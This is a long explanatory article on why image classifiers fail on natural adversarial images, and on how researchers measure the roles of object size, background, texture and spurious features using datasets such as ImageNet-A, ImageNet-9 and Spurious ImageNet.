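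The method works because ImageNet-A has a strong center bias, meaning the most useful part of the picture is usually in the middle. Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in and out around nine points in a 3 by 3 grid and, for each point, counted how many photographs ResNet-50 could classify correctly at one or more zoom levels. The center did about 25 percentage points better than the worst of the other positions. On ordinary ImageNet photographs and on collections of drawings, the difference was only about one to five points. A likely reason for the bias is that people tend to center a small animal when they photograph it.

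This makes ImageNet-A harder to use as a benchmark, because a new model could score higher by giving more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognizing objects in unusual forms.

ResNet-50's gain again starts from near zero, so other ImageNet-trained networks provide a better test. Taesiri and colleagues classified many zoomed-in crops from all over each photograph and used the most confident answer. This method doesn't require knowing the correct label or where the object is.

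| Network | Standard crop | Most confident zoomed-in crop |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| VGG-16 | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation | 3.9% | 27.9% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same rule lowered the accuracy of the first four networks by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The gain on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't come simply from giving a network more attempts. AlexNet's small gain suggests that a weak network benefits little from a closer view of an object it can't recognize.

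Taesiri and colleagues also report a much higher set of scores, which are easy to misread. They made 324 crops of each photograph, using 36 scales at each of the nine points, and counted the photograph as solved if the network got *any* of them right. ResNet-50 scored 66.7% by this standard and ViT-B/32 scored 78.0%. But ImageNet-A has only 200 classes. Taesiri and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 100%, since there are more attempts than classes. Independent random guesses would actually succeed on

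$$1 - \left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

of the photographs, which is still higher than either network's score. The networks aren't worse than guessing in any useful sense, because their answers to overlapping crops tend to repeat the same mistake. But a score that random guessing can beat doesn't show that the network would recognize the object if it looked in the right place.

With the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 scored 55.7%, far above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. This figure is more meaningful, but it is still an upper limit because Taesiri and colleagues used the correct labels to choose those crops and again counted a photograph as solved if at least one crop gave the right answer. A classifier in use would have to choose among the 36 predictions without the correct label.

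### What remains after cropping

To study the errors that remain, Li and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus. Starting with the hand-drawn boxes, they discarded photographs in which the object was far smaller than usual for its class, and those that ResNet-50 classified correctly once cropped. They then trimmed each of the 3,286 remaining photographs until the object filled about the same share of the picture as it does in ImageNet (12% for a volleyball, 68% for a red fox).

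Cropping the photographs raised ResNeXt-101's score from 5.2% to 13.4%. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp did best, rising from 35.5% to 49.6%. These gains understate the effect of cropping, because Li and colleagues had already removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly once they were cropped.

For a human comparison, four adults studied three training photographs for each class and then took a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two who reached 90% then labeled 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. The best network scored almost 30 points lower. Two people are a small sample, and the second filter made the set especially hard for networks like ResNet-50. Even so, the result shows that a network can fail badly on these objects when most of the background is gone.

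Some of the remaining errors seem to come from pose or occlusion. For example, Li and colleagues suggest that the animals' unusual shapes led ResNet-50 to label a chameleon "lynx" and a red fox "flamingo". They attribute the gap between networks and people to differences in the objects themselves, including unusual angles and poor image quality, but they didn't measure how much each one contributes.

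Other objects in the picture are another source of error, and cropping removes many of them along with the background. ImageNet-A was meant to exclude photographs showing more than one of its 200 classes, but objects from outside that list were allowed. Taesiri and colleagues ran an object detector covering 1,203 kinds of object and found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. The difference was statistically very clear, but it doesn't show how many errors the extra objects cause.

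Wrong labels account for a small share of the failure. While drawing the boxes, Li and colleagues' volunteers removed 127 photographs, or 1.7% of the dataset, because they showed several classes or an object the volunteers couldn't recognize even when told what it was. One photograph labeled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and some supposed cucumber slices were eyeshades. A picture labeled "lynx" also contained chairs, another ImageNet-A class.

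The true number of bad labels may be higher, because volunteers who have already read a label may accept it too readily. Both people in the later test failed to correctly label the same 47 of the 600 photographs, or about 8%. Some of these photographs may have wrong labels, while others may just be hard to identify. Networks also did worst on these photographs. Even if all 47 were unfair tests, they would explain only a small part of an error rate above 90%.

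### Texture and color

The 2019 abstract lists texture as one of the three causes. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment that Geirhos and several co-authors published the same year. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane covered in the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape.

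*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with that experiment. The borrowed "texture" also carried color and pieces of the other object's outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. The second problem resembles the dilution of small objects in ImageNet-A. A network that adds up evidence from across the picture will favor whichever cue covers the most area, even if it has no preference for texture.

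Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, converted pictures to grayscale to remove color, and cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. A 3 by 3 shuffle mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 shuffle also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. They tested 20 people on the same pictures. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

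| | Texture smoothed | Color removed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on the shapes of parts than on texture or color. This fits some of the mistakes on ImageNet-A, such as labeling any thin radiating lines as a harvestman. It also fits the finding that training on pictures repainted in the textures of artworks barely helped on ImageNet-A.

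But this doesn't rule out texture as a cause of errors on ImageNet-A. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which differ from ImageNet-A about as much as ImageNet photographs can. Removing a helpful cue is also different from adding a misleading one. A network may recognize a typical butterfly without its fine texture and still misclassify one covered by a piece of gauze. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods only weaken each cue and can introduce artifacts, such as the edges between shuffled squares.

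### What share can background have?

Cropping removed between 26% and 31% of the errors of the three ResNeXt networks, none of which was used to select the photographs. That reduction combines the effects of removing the background and enlarging the object. If the background accounts for two-thirds of it, as Li and colleagues found for ResNet-50, removing the background corrects about 17% to 21% of the errors. The same calculation gives about 12% for EfficientNet-B7 without AdvProp. The two-thirds figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from one network, whose starting score was zero by construction.

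The true share could be larger, because a rectangular crop leaves some background in its corners and can also remove context that would have helped. Background may also do harm during training. If a network can label most of its training photographs of shovels by detecting snow, it may never learn much about shovels. It would then fail on a cropped shovel, and we would count that as a failure to recognize the object even though it originally came from relying on the snow.

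But a fifth may also be too much to attribute to shortcuts. Cropping removes distracting objects and empty space as well as misleading scenery, and only some of the errors it corrects come from a learned association like the one between snow and shovels.

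## What happens when only the background is changed?

When researchers change only the background behind an object, ImageNet-trained classifiers typically lose 6 to 19 percentage points of accuracy. The loss depends on the classifier and on how the researchers choose the new background.

### Why paste objects onto new backgrounds?

Collected photographs can't isolate the effect of the background, because other things change with it. A stingray on the shore is out of the water, but it may also be smaller in the frame, seen from an unusual angle or half hidden by seaweed. Any of these could be why a classifier gets the photograph wrong. Cropping has a similar problem, because it enlarges the object while removing its surroundings.

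Suppose a researcher instead cuts out one stingray and pastes it, at the same size, onto a picture of the sea and a picture of a desert. The stingray's pixels are identical in both images, so if a classifier does better on the sea images over many such pairs, the reason must be the background or the way the object fits into it.

Images made by pasting an object onto a new background aren't natural adversarial images. The object can have a ragged edge, light from the wrong direction, no shadow, or a thin rim of its old background, and a classifier may misclassify the image because of the edge alone. Comparing pasted images with the original photographs would therefore mix up the effect of these artifacts with the effect of the background. Researchers can avoid this by comparing pasted images that have different backgrounds, provided the artifacts reduce accuracy by about the same amount on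 both.

### Nine classes

Xiao and colleagues built a widely used set of such tests, ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs in each. The classes are broad because too few photographs in each ordinary ImageNet class come with a box around the object. They then made several edited versions of every photograph:

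- **Background only.** They filled the box around the object with black, or covered it with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene.
- **Silhouette.** They blacked out only the object itself, which leaves its outline visible.
- **Object only.** They put the object on plain black.
- **Mixed.** They pasted the object onto a background from another photograph of its own class, from a random class, or always from the next class on the list.

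They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed the worst cutouts from the test set by hand. They avoided neural networks that fill in holes realistically, because such a network might learn to fill a hole in a flower by painting an insect there.

#### Can a network name an object it can't see?

A ResNet-50 that trained only on backgrounds scored between 42% and 49% on the unedited test photographs, depending on how Xiao and colleagues had removed the objects. Random guessing would score 11%. On new pictures edited in the same way as its training pictures, it did somewhat better, with 50% for the tiled version and 54% for the black boxes. (The 71% for silhouettes is less surprising, since an outline shows a good deal about an object.)

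Some of the accuracy on background-only pictures comes from the hole where the object was, rather than from the scenery. The size of the hole indicates the size of the object, which is a clue to its class. A network trained only on objects against black, which had therefore learned nothing about scenery, still scored about 23% on these pictures.

These results show that the background contains information a network can learn, but not how much a network uses that information when the object is also visible, which the mixed pictures measure.

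#### The background gap

For five networks trained on ImageNet, the background gap (own-class accuracy minus random-class accuracy) ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. For five networks trained only on the nine broad classes it ranged from 12.6 to 22.0. The two groups have the ResNet-50 in common:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.2% | 96.3% |
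| Background only (tiled) | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Pasted, own-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Pasted, random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points of accuracy when objects were moved to other backgrounds of their own class. Making the class of the background random lowered accuracy further, by less than half that amount. Anyone who compared only the random-background images with the unedited photographs would have measured a loss of almost 20 points and wrongly attributed all of it to the background.

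Artifacts probably explain much of that first loss, but perhaps not all. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck may be placed on a tree trunk, and the test counts this as a matching background. The gap of 6.0 may therefore be too low. The gap also depends on the network. Another ordinary ResNet-50, the baseline in the adversarial training experiments described earlier, had a gap of 9.7.

It is unclear why ImageNet training produces a smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues suspected that telling apart many similar classes forces a network to rely on the object, so they trained networks on the same photographs with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones. This reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Using 16 times as many training photographs raised accuracy but hardly affected the gap. Only training on randomized backgrounds nearly eliminated it.

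#### How many photographs need their background?

Xiao and colleagues report that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly. They counted a photograph if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the object when they pasted it onto a background from a random class.

"Need" is too strong a word, because some of those pasted objects were misclassified due to a poor cutout, and others because the particular new background was misleading. The 35% also comes from a fairly weak network, a ResNet-50 trained on the 45,405 photographs of the smaller training set. It scored 86.0% on unedited photographs, 73.8% on own-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones, so over a third of the loss occurred even when the new background came from the object's own class. The ResNet-50 trained on more photographs of the same nine classes lost 21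 points between unedited photographs and random backgrounds, compared with 32 for the weaker one.

In the opposite case, which is closer to a natural adversarial image, the network misclassifies the unedited photograph, makes the same error from the background alone, and classifies the object correctly on a random background. This happened with about 3% of the photographs for the weaker network. It misclassified 14% of unedited photographs in all, so a misleading background accounts for roughly a fifth of its errors. That is close to the estimate for ImageNet-A, though the two estimates come from different networks and methods, and these photographs, unlike those in ImageNet-A, were not selected for being difficult.

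#### The worst background

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. (Xiao and colleagues round this to 88% in the abstract of the final version.)

This number describes what an attacker could achieve after trying every available background, so it should not be read as a failure rate. With many backgrounds to try, even rare failures are easy to find. Suppose each object can be placed on 3,600 backgrounds, 450 from each of the other eight classes, and each pairing independently has a one in 1,700 chance of fooling the classifier. Then about 87.5% of the objects will have at least one background that fools it.

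In practice the pairings aren't independent, because a few backgrounds cause many of the errors. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. All the insect backgrounds together succeeded on 67%, so the rest added only 15 percentage points. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to search for long, since a few very insect-like scenes work on most kinds of object.

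### Why do better models use backgrounds more but suffer less?

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks get more information from backgrounds but lose less accuracy when the backgrounds change. This seems contradictory, because a network that has learned more about backgrounds should be easier to mislead with them.

The networks trained on nine classes support the explanation suggested earlier, that better networks also recognize objects more reliably. Each row of the table is one network, and the last column is the factor by which an own-class background multiplies the network's odds of being right, compared with a random one. (Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3.)

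| Unedited | Background only | Own-class background | Random background | Gap | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 2.7 |
| 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 2.9 |
| 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 2.9 |
| 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 2.7 |
| 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 2.9 |

The gap falls from 22 points to 13, but the factor hardly changes. The background seems to carry about the same weight in all five networks. The better networks have smaller gaps because they get stronger evidence from the object, so the same evidence from the background changes fewer answers. A factor of 2.8 raises accuracy from 50% to 74% when the odds of a correct answer are even, but only from 95% to 98% when they are already 20 to 1.

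Training a ResNet-50 on four times as many photographs of the nine classes raised its score on silhouettes from 42% to 56%, but its score on images with a black box over the object rose only from 33% to 34%. The model mostly learned more about shape from the extra photographs.

The factor is smaller for the five ImageNet-trained networks, between 1.4 and 1.9, and it doesn't decline steadily as accuracy rises. The least accurate network has a factor of 1.8 and the most accurate has a factor of 1.7. Five networks are too few to establish whether the factor declines with accuracy, and their ImageNet accuracies, between 68% and 80%, are low by current standards.

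If this account is right, the background can still determine a network's answer when the object is small, partly hidden or oddly posed, even if the network classifies clear photographs correctly after their backgrounds are changed. A small average gap is therefore only limited evidence that a network will handle natural adversarial images well.

### Does a stranger background do more harm?

Picking a background from a random class is a crude way to mislead a classifier, because some backgrounds are more out of place than others. A dog hardly looks out of place on a background from a photograph of a wolf, but it does inside a washing machine. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) replaced the two categories "own class" and "random class" with a scale.

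To build the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark, researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with an inpainting program, inspecting every result and redoing the poor ones. They also collected 12,321 cutouts of objects from 918 ImageNet classes. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four cutouts from each class onto each of 260 backgrounds at random positions, which produced 953,862 pictures.

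#### Measuring the distance

The distance between an object and a background is the distance between two classes, the object's own and that of the object originally in the scene. It comes from inside trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and it computes that class's score by multiplying these weights with the picture's final features and adding up the results. Classes that share visual features tend to have similar weights. The dissimilarity of two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

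$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between two classes' lists of numbers is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten classifiers, put the ten sets of values on a common scale, and averaged them. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds, and a holster is close to weapons. For each background, they then ranked the classes from nearest to most distant and grouped the ranks in bins of 25.

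#### A steady decline

All 35 models tested became gradually less accurate as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy fell by between 9 and 19 points from the nearest 25 classes to the most distant 25, with an average drop of 14.5 points. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Putting an object on black, white or random noise lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph. When the object was removed, six representative models still named its exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong best guesses were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, whereas shuffling the labels would have produced 2.9%.

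Accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of the 260 backgrounds, but it tended to rise on the other 76, strongly so on 25 of them. The backgrounds that reduced accuracy most were mostly natural scenes, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often had a weak or reversed effect. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that this may be because a forest creates strong expectations about what will be in it, whereas almost anything can lie on a table. Different object classes can't explain the pattern, since every background received objects from the same 918 classes.

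#### Could the pasting explain it?

Even with random placement, the distant classes could happen to contain smaller objects or rougher cutouts than the near ones. Accuracy would then fall with distance for reasons unrelated to the background.

Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including position, size, rotation and the complexity of the outline. None had a correlation with distance stronger than 0.027. The size of the box around the object made the largest harmful contribution, explaining 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

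They then estimated the decline again, adjusting for these properties and for some backgrounds and individual cutouts being harder than others. Adjusting for position, size and background barely changed the decline, but adjusting for differences between cutouts reduced the average to 9.9 points. About a third of the original effect therefore seems to come from which objects ended up at a distance. The remaining decline was still clear in every model. On a separate set of 30,000 pictures, also adjusting for how sharply each object's edge stood out from the scene changed almost nothing.

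These controls can't separate the effect of a background's meaning from the effect of its visual fit with the object. A desert differs from the sea in light and color as well as in what people expect to find there, so a pasted fish may look wrong in the desert for either reason.

#### Is the scale circular?

Bersch and colleagues used a scale derived from classifiers to explain classifiers' errors, and eight of the ten classifiers that defined the scale were among the 35 models tested. If a model's own weights had produced the effect, those eight should have shown the steepest declines. They lost 15.4 points on average, less than the 17.2 lost by six closely related models not used to define the scale, but more than the 13.3 lost by 21 models from unrelated families.

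Bersch and colleagues also tested each of the eight models on a scale derived from that model's weights alone. Seven of them lost about as much on their own scale as on the other models' scales (11.4 and 11.1 points). ResNet-101 lost 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the others, but its scale also produced steep declines for the other models.

On new distance scales built from three networks that had first learned without labels, accuracy fell by an average of 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points. But the decline was not steady on every reasonable measure of distance. When Bersch and colleagues compared classes by how alike their photographs look, or by the number of steps between them in WordNet (a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories), accuracy first fell and then rose. For most models, accuracy also did not decline steadily with the distance between the written class names.

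So the finding isn't that accuracy falls steadily as a background becomes stranger to a person. It concerns one kind of distance, which measures how differently classifiers weight the features of two classes. Simple arithmetic suggests why that kind would matter. Suppose all the weight lists have length 1, and a background contributes $s$ times its own class's list to the picture's final features. It then adds

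$$u_{\text{object}} \cdot (s \, u_{\text{background}}) = s\,(1 - D)$$

to the score for the object's class. A near background with $D = 0.2$ adds $0.8s$, and a distant one with $D = 0.9$ adds only $0.1s$. In this simplified picture, part of the decline is the loss of help that a related background would have given. It leaves out the rival classes, whose scores the background also changes, and so can't explain why some backgrounds reverse the trend.

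### Can a network find the object and still get it wrong?

A classifier might fail on a strange background because it doesn't recognize the object, or because it recognizes the object but the background has more influence on its output. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

This network carries a list of numbers for each of 196 patches through 12 layers, or blocks. It also carries an additional list, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch but gathers information from them. The final layer uses only the CLS token to classify the image. Applying that same layer to any patch's list shows which class the patch would indicate by itself. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

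Bersch and colleagues applied it to 75,000 of their pictures. If the network's answer was wrong although at least 20 patches indicated the correct class, they called the error "found but lost". If fewer than 20 did, they called it "no detection". The results were as follows:

| | Share of pictures | Patches naming the object at the end | Correct class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found but lost | 14.1% | about 54 | 98.7% |
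| No detection | 28.7% | about 3.5 | 37% |

In the found-but-lost pictures, the correct class usually ranked second. The patches and the CLS token both moved toward the correct class up to the second-to-last block. In the last block, the patches kept moving toward it, but the CLS token moved away.

#### Recovering the lost answers

If the right answer is usually second, it may be possible to tell when to promote it. Bersch and colleagues noticed that the patches that indicated the object tended to sit close together, since an object occupies one place, while the patches for the wrong answer were more scattered. They replaced the network's first choice with its second if all of the following held:

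- The two scores differed by less than 1.
- In the second-to-last block, the second choice's patches were closer to their center than the first choice's patches were to theirs, by more than one patch width on average.
- The two classes were more than 0.5 apart on the scale of distance, which runs from 0 to 1. This prevents swaps between near neighbors such as two breeds of dog.

The rule doesn't use the correct label. It fixed 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain is 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points.

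This figure is probably optimistic, because Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the gain. When they applied the same thresholds to four other vision transformers, the gains were only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the smallest network, the rule fixed fewer found-but-lost errors than it introduced new errors, and it produced a net gain only because it also fixed other errors. One of the four had no CLS token and averaged its patches instead, so a faulty token can't be the whole explanation.

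Losing the object also doesn't explain most of the harm from distant backgrounds. Found-but-lost pictures made up only a third of all errors, and their share changed modestly with distance. Most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object. A strange background seems mainly to interfere with recognizing the object in the first place. Bersch and colleagues say they haven't established the cause of the found-but-lost errors.

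#### The same test on ImageNet-A

There is similar evidence from convolutional networks and from real natural adversarial images. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, starts from the averaging step that can make a small object count for little. When a network averages its features over a grid and then applies one linear layer, the score for each class is exactly the average of the scores that the same layer would give to each cell:

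$$z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i.$$

One can get a class prediction for every cell without retraining the network. Karjauv counted how often the prediction for at least one cell was correct on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Correct class in at least one cell |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin | 18.0% | 51.1% |
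| MaxViT | 23.3% | 56.9% |

The right-hand column is lenient because a network gets many chances per picture. Independent random guesses on a 7 by 7 grid would include the correct class in 5% of pictures with 1,000 classes and 22% with 200. A usable classifier would also need a way to choose the right cell. Still, ResNet-50's 38.9% is well above both figures, which suggests that averaging makes the network miss some objects it has partly recognized.

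Karjauv's tests on ordinary ImageNet photographs separate object and background more directly. Hiding everything outside the box around the object barely changed how often the cells inside it predicted the right class (from 33.7% to 33.5% for ResNet-50). When the object was hidden instead, at least one cell still predicted its class in 25% to 38% of photographs, depending on the network. So in these convolutional networks, the background seems to act more by adding votes from elsewhere in the image than by corrupting the evidence at the object's location. These votes would often help, because the backgrounds in ordinary photographs mostly suit their objects.

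The two studies don't fully agree. Karjauv's results point more to the averaging, while those of Bersch and colleagues point more to failure to detect the object. Some of the difference comes from their criteria for detection, since Karjauv requires only one cell and Bersch and colleagues require 20 patches.

The object normally matters more than the background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri (2022) added random noise to one part of a photograph at a time, and models were on average more sensitive to noise on the object. But on some photographs, noise in the background did much more damage, even to highly accurate models.

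### Photographs from new places

Real photographs can confirm that the effect isn't a product of pasting, though they don't isolate it as well. Camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, come close to a natural experiment because every picture from one camera has nearly the same background. A classifier can learn which species are common at each camera and recognize the place instead of the animal. To test for this, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from locations that were not in the classifier's training data, and its accuracy dropped substantially. A new location also brings different light, distances and camera angles, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

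Xiao and colleagues cite both the camera-trap study and ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019) as evidence that models do much worse when the backgrounds in training and testing differ. ObjectNet is weaker evidence for this because its objects also have unusual rotations, and a chair lying on its side might confuse a classifier against any background. The pasted pictures keep the object in roughly its original pose, so they are better evidence that changing the background alone reduces accuracy.

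#### Crops and clinics

Specialist collections often have a different kind of background cue. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes an experiment on PlantVillage, a collection of photographs of plant leaves. A model given only eight background pixels from each photograph picked the right class 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance.

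Eight pixels are too few to show a field or a greenhouse, but they can show the color of a backdrop or the lighting on the day, which presumably differed between classes because of how people took the pictures. Disease doesn't make a leaf more likely to have a gray backdrop, whereas cows really are more likely to stand on grass. A classifier that relies on such a cue could fail on every photograph taken in a real field, even when nothing about the scene is misleading or strange.

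Other datasets have the same problem. In a study of eight agricultural datasets that Dalal and colleagues summarize, networks classified patches of mostly background better than chance on six. Unequal class sizes explained only part of this. In another study, of thirteen cancer pathology datasets, networks reached up to 93% on regions without any clinical content. The harm is obvious with chest X-rays. Networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital had taken an image, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, the hospital became a cue for the disease.

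To find out what the networks detect in such patches, Dalal and colleagues measured each patch's edges, texture and other visual properties, and searched for properties that correlated with strong activity in particular neurons. They tested 48,013 of these links on new images, and 27.4% held up. Edge and texture measurements did best. The share that held up was much higher in the middle layers (40.2%) than in the deep ones (12.0%), which are closer to the network's output.

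The strength of the background cue did not predict how readable the neurons were. Cassava, which had one of the strongest cues, had the lowest share of confirmed links, 19.2%, and sugarcane, with a moderate cue, had the highest, 40.5%. Inspecting neurons for recognizable properties would therefore be a poor way to find out which classifiers depend on background, and testing the classifiers on altered or restricted images is more direct.

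## Can such images be found or made on purpose?

People can find natural adversarial images on purpose, probably by trying between ten and a few hundred photographs for a class like "dragonfly". They can also generate realistic images that cause similar errors. Neither approach requires access to the classifier's internals, although some generation methods use them.

People can exploit a classifier's weakness if they can cause the error at will. Suppose a classifier tends to label a photograph "hummingbird" whenever it contains a hummingbird feeder. Someone who knows this can choose a photograph that contains a feeder, or hang up a feeder and photograph it. The staged photograph would still be unedited, and feeders aren't made to deceive classifiers, so it seems fair to call the picture natural.

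Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers could copy a classifier's known errors. This depends on different networks sharing those errors, so that an attacker could find images that a freely available network misclassifies and expect a private one to misclassify many of them too. That is more plausible if both networks were trained on ImageNet-1K than if a company trained its classifier on its own pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of an attacker doing this.

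### Searching existing photographs

The simplest route is to try photographs until one fails. If a share $p$ of valid photographs fools the model and the tries are independent, the expected number of tries is

$$E[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}\,p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

We can use the 11% of dragonfly photographs that passed ImageNet-A's first filter as a rough value of $p$. At that rate, a search would take about nine photographs on average. Half of all searches would succeed within six, and about one in twenty would still be unsuccessful after 26.

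The 11% is uncertain because it includes unclear and wrongly labeled photographs. If half of the photographs in that 11% were unusable, $p$ would be about half as large and the average search would take about 18 photographs. A much more cautious estimate is that the students could have found 400 good photographs among the 81,413 downloads, instead of the 80 they chose. Then $p$ would be 0.5% and the average search would take about 200 photographs.

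That last figure probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker, who needs only one wrong prediction per photograph and can use common confusions as well as rare ones. A computer can classify even 200 photographs quickly, and a person would have to look only at the ones it got wrong.

If the errors transfer as well as those in ImageNet-A did, the attacker could do the whole search offline, and one submission to the real target might be enough.

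In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar search on ImageNet's own photographs, keeping those that several models all got wrong. CLIP ViT-B/16, which wasn't one of those models, scored 11.1% on these photographs, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet as a whole. Some of this drop may come from bad labels, since every good model will "misclassify" a photograph whose label is wrong.

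Searching at random is much less efficient if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. If the 11% of photographs that the classifier gets wrong were spread evenly over 100 wrong labels, finding a dragonfly that it calls a banana would take about 900 photographs. Real errors cluster, though, and an attacker who knows which context a label depends on can search photographs with that context.

### Collecting the context without the object

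Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such contexts. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can produce the class label when the object is absent.

Their method starts with the products of weights and final features that a network's last layer adds up to get the score for class $k$. Neuhaus and colleagues listed these products for every training photograph of the class. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across a collection. This splits the score into parts:

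$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the score for picture $x$. One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%.

Changing a plain gray image, within an L2 limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible shows what a component responds to. For the feeder component, the result looks like a feeder with no bird. If the network confidently labels that picture "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce the label. The method needs an adversarially trained network, because on an ordinary one it produces meaningless noise.

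For each class, one person looked at the ten components whose pictures got the highest confidence, along with the training photographs that activated them most. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, across 233 classes. An earlier search with looser criteria had found 630 in 357 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They sorted the nine million pictures in a public collection, OpenImages, by $\alpha_l$ and took the top 625 that the adversarially trained network assigned to the class. The number of these that didn't show the object and also fooled three ordinary networks ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", which the networks associate with graffiti.

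That is between one in eight and one in three or four. This rate can't be compared with the 11% for dragonflies, because all 625 images had already received the label from one network and came from the top of a very long list. But each success here means that all four networks gave the image a *chosen* wrong label. The ranking used a network's internals, though not those of the three ordinary networks.

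#### Spurious ImageNet

Spurious ImageNet, the dataset built this way, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the object's label.

The score is the chance that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the feature alone. A classifier that always gives hummingbird photographs a higher hummingbird probability than feeder photographs scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. Averaged over the 100 classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630. Two ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1K scored higher, ConvNeXt-L (a convolutional network) at 0.803 and ViT-B (a vision transformer) at 0.850. The ResNet-50's score is probably too low because it was used to help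 select the photographs, but the other two weren't used to select them and still scored well below 1.

An ordinary test wouldn't reveal most of these errors. ImageNet's test photographs each contain an object from one of the 1,000 classes, so they rarely show a feeder by itself. A classifier can label every hummingbird correctly and still mislabel empty feeders as hummingbirds.

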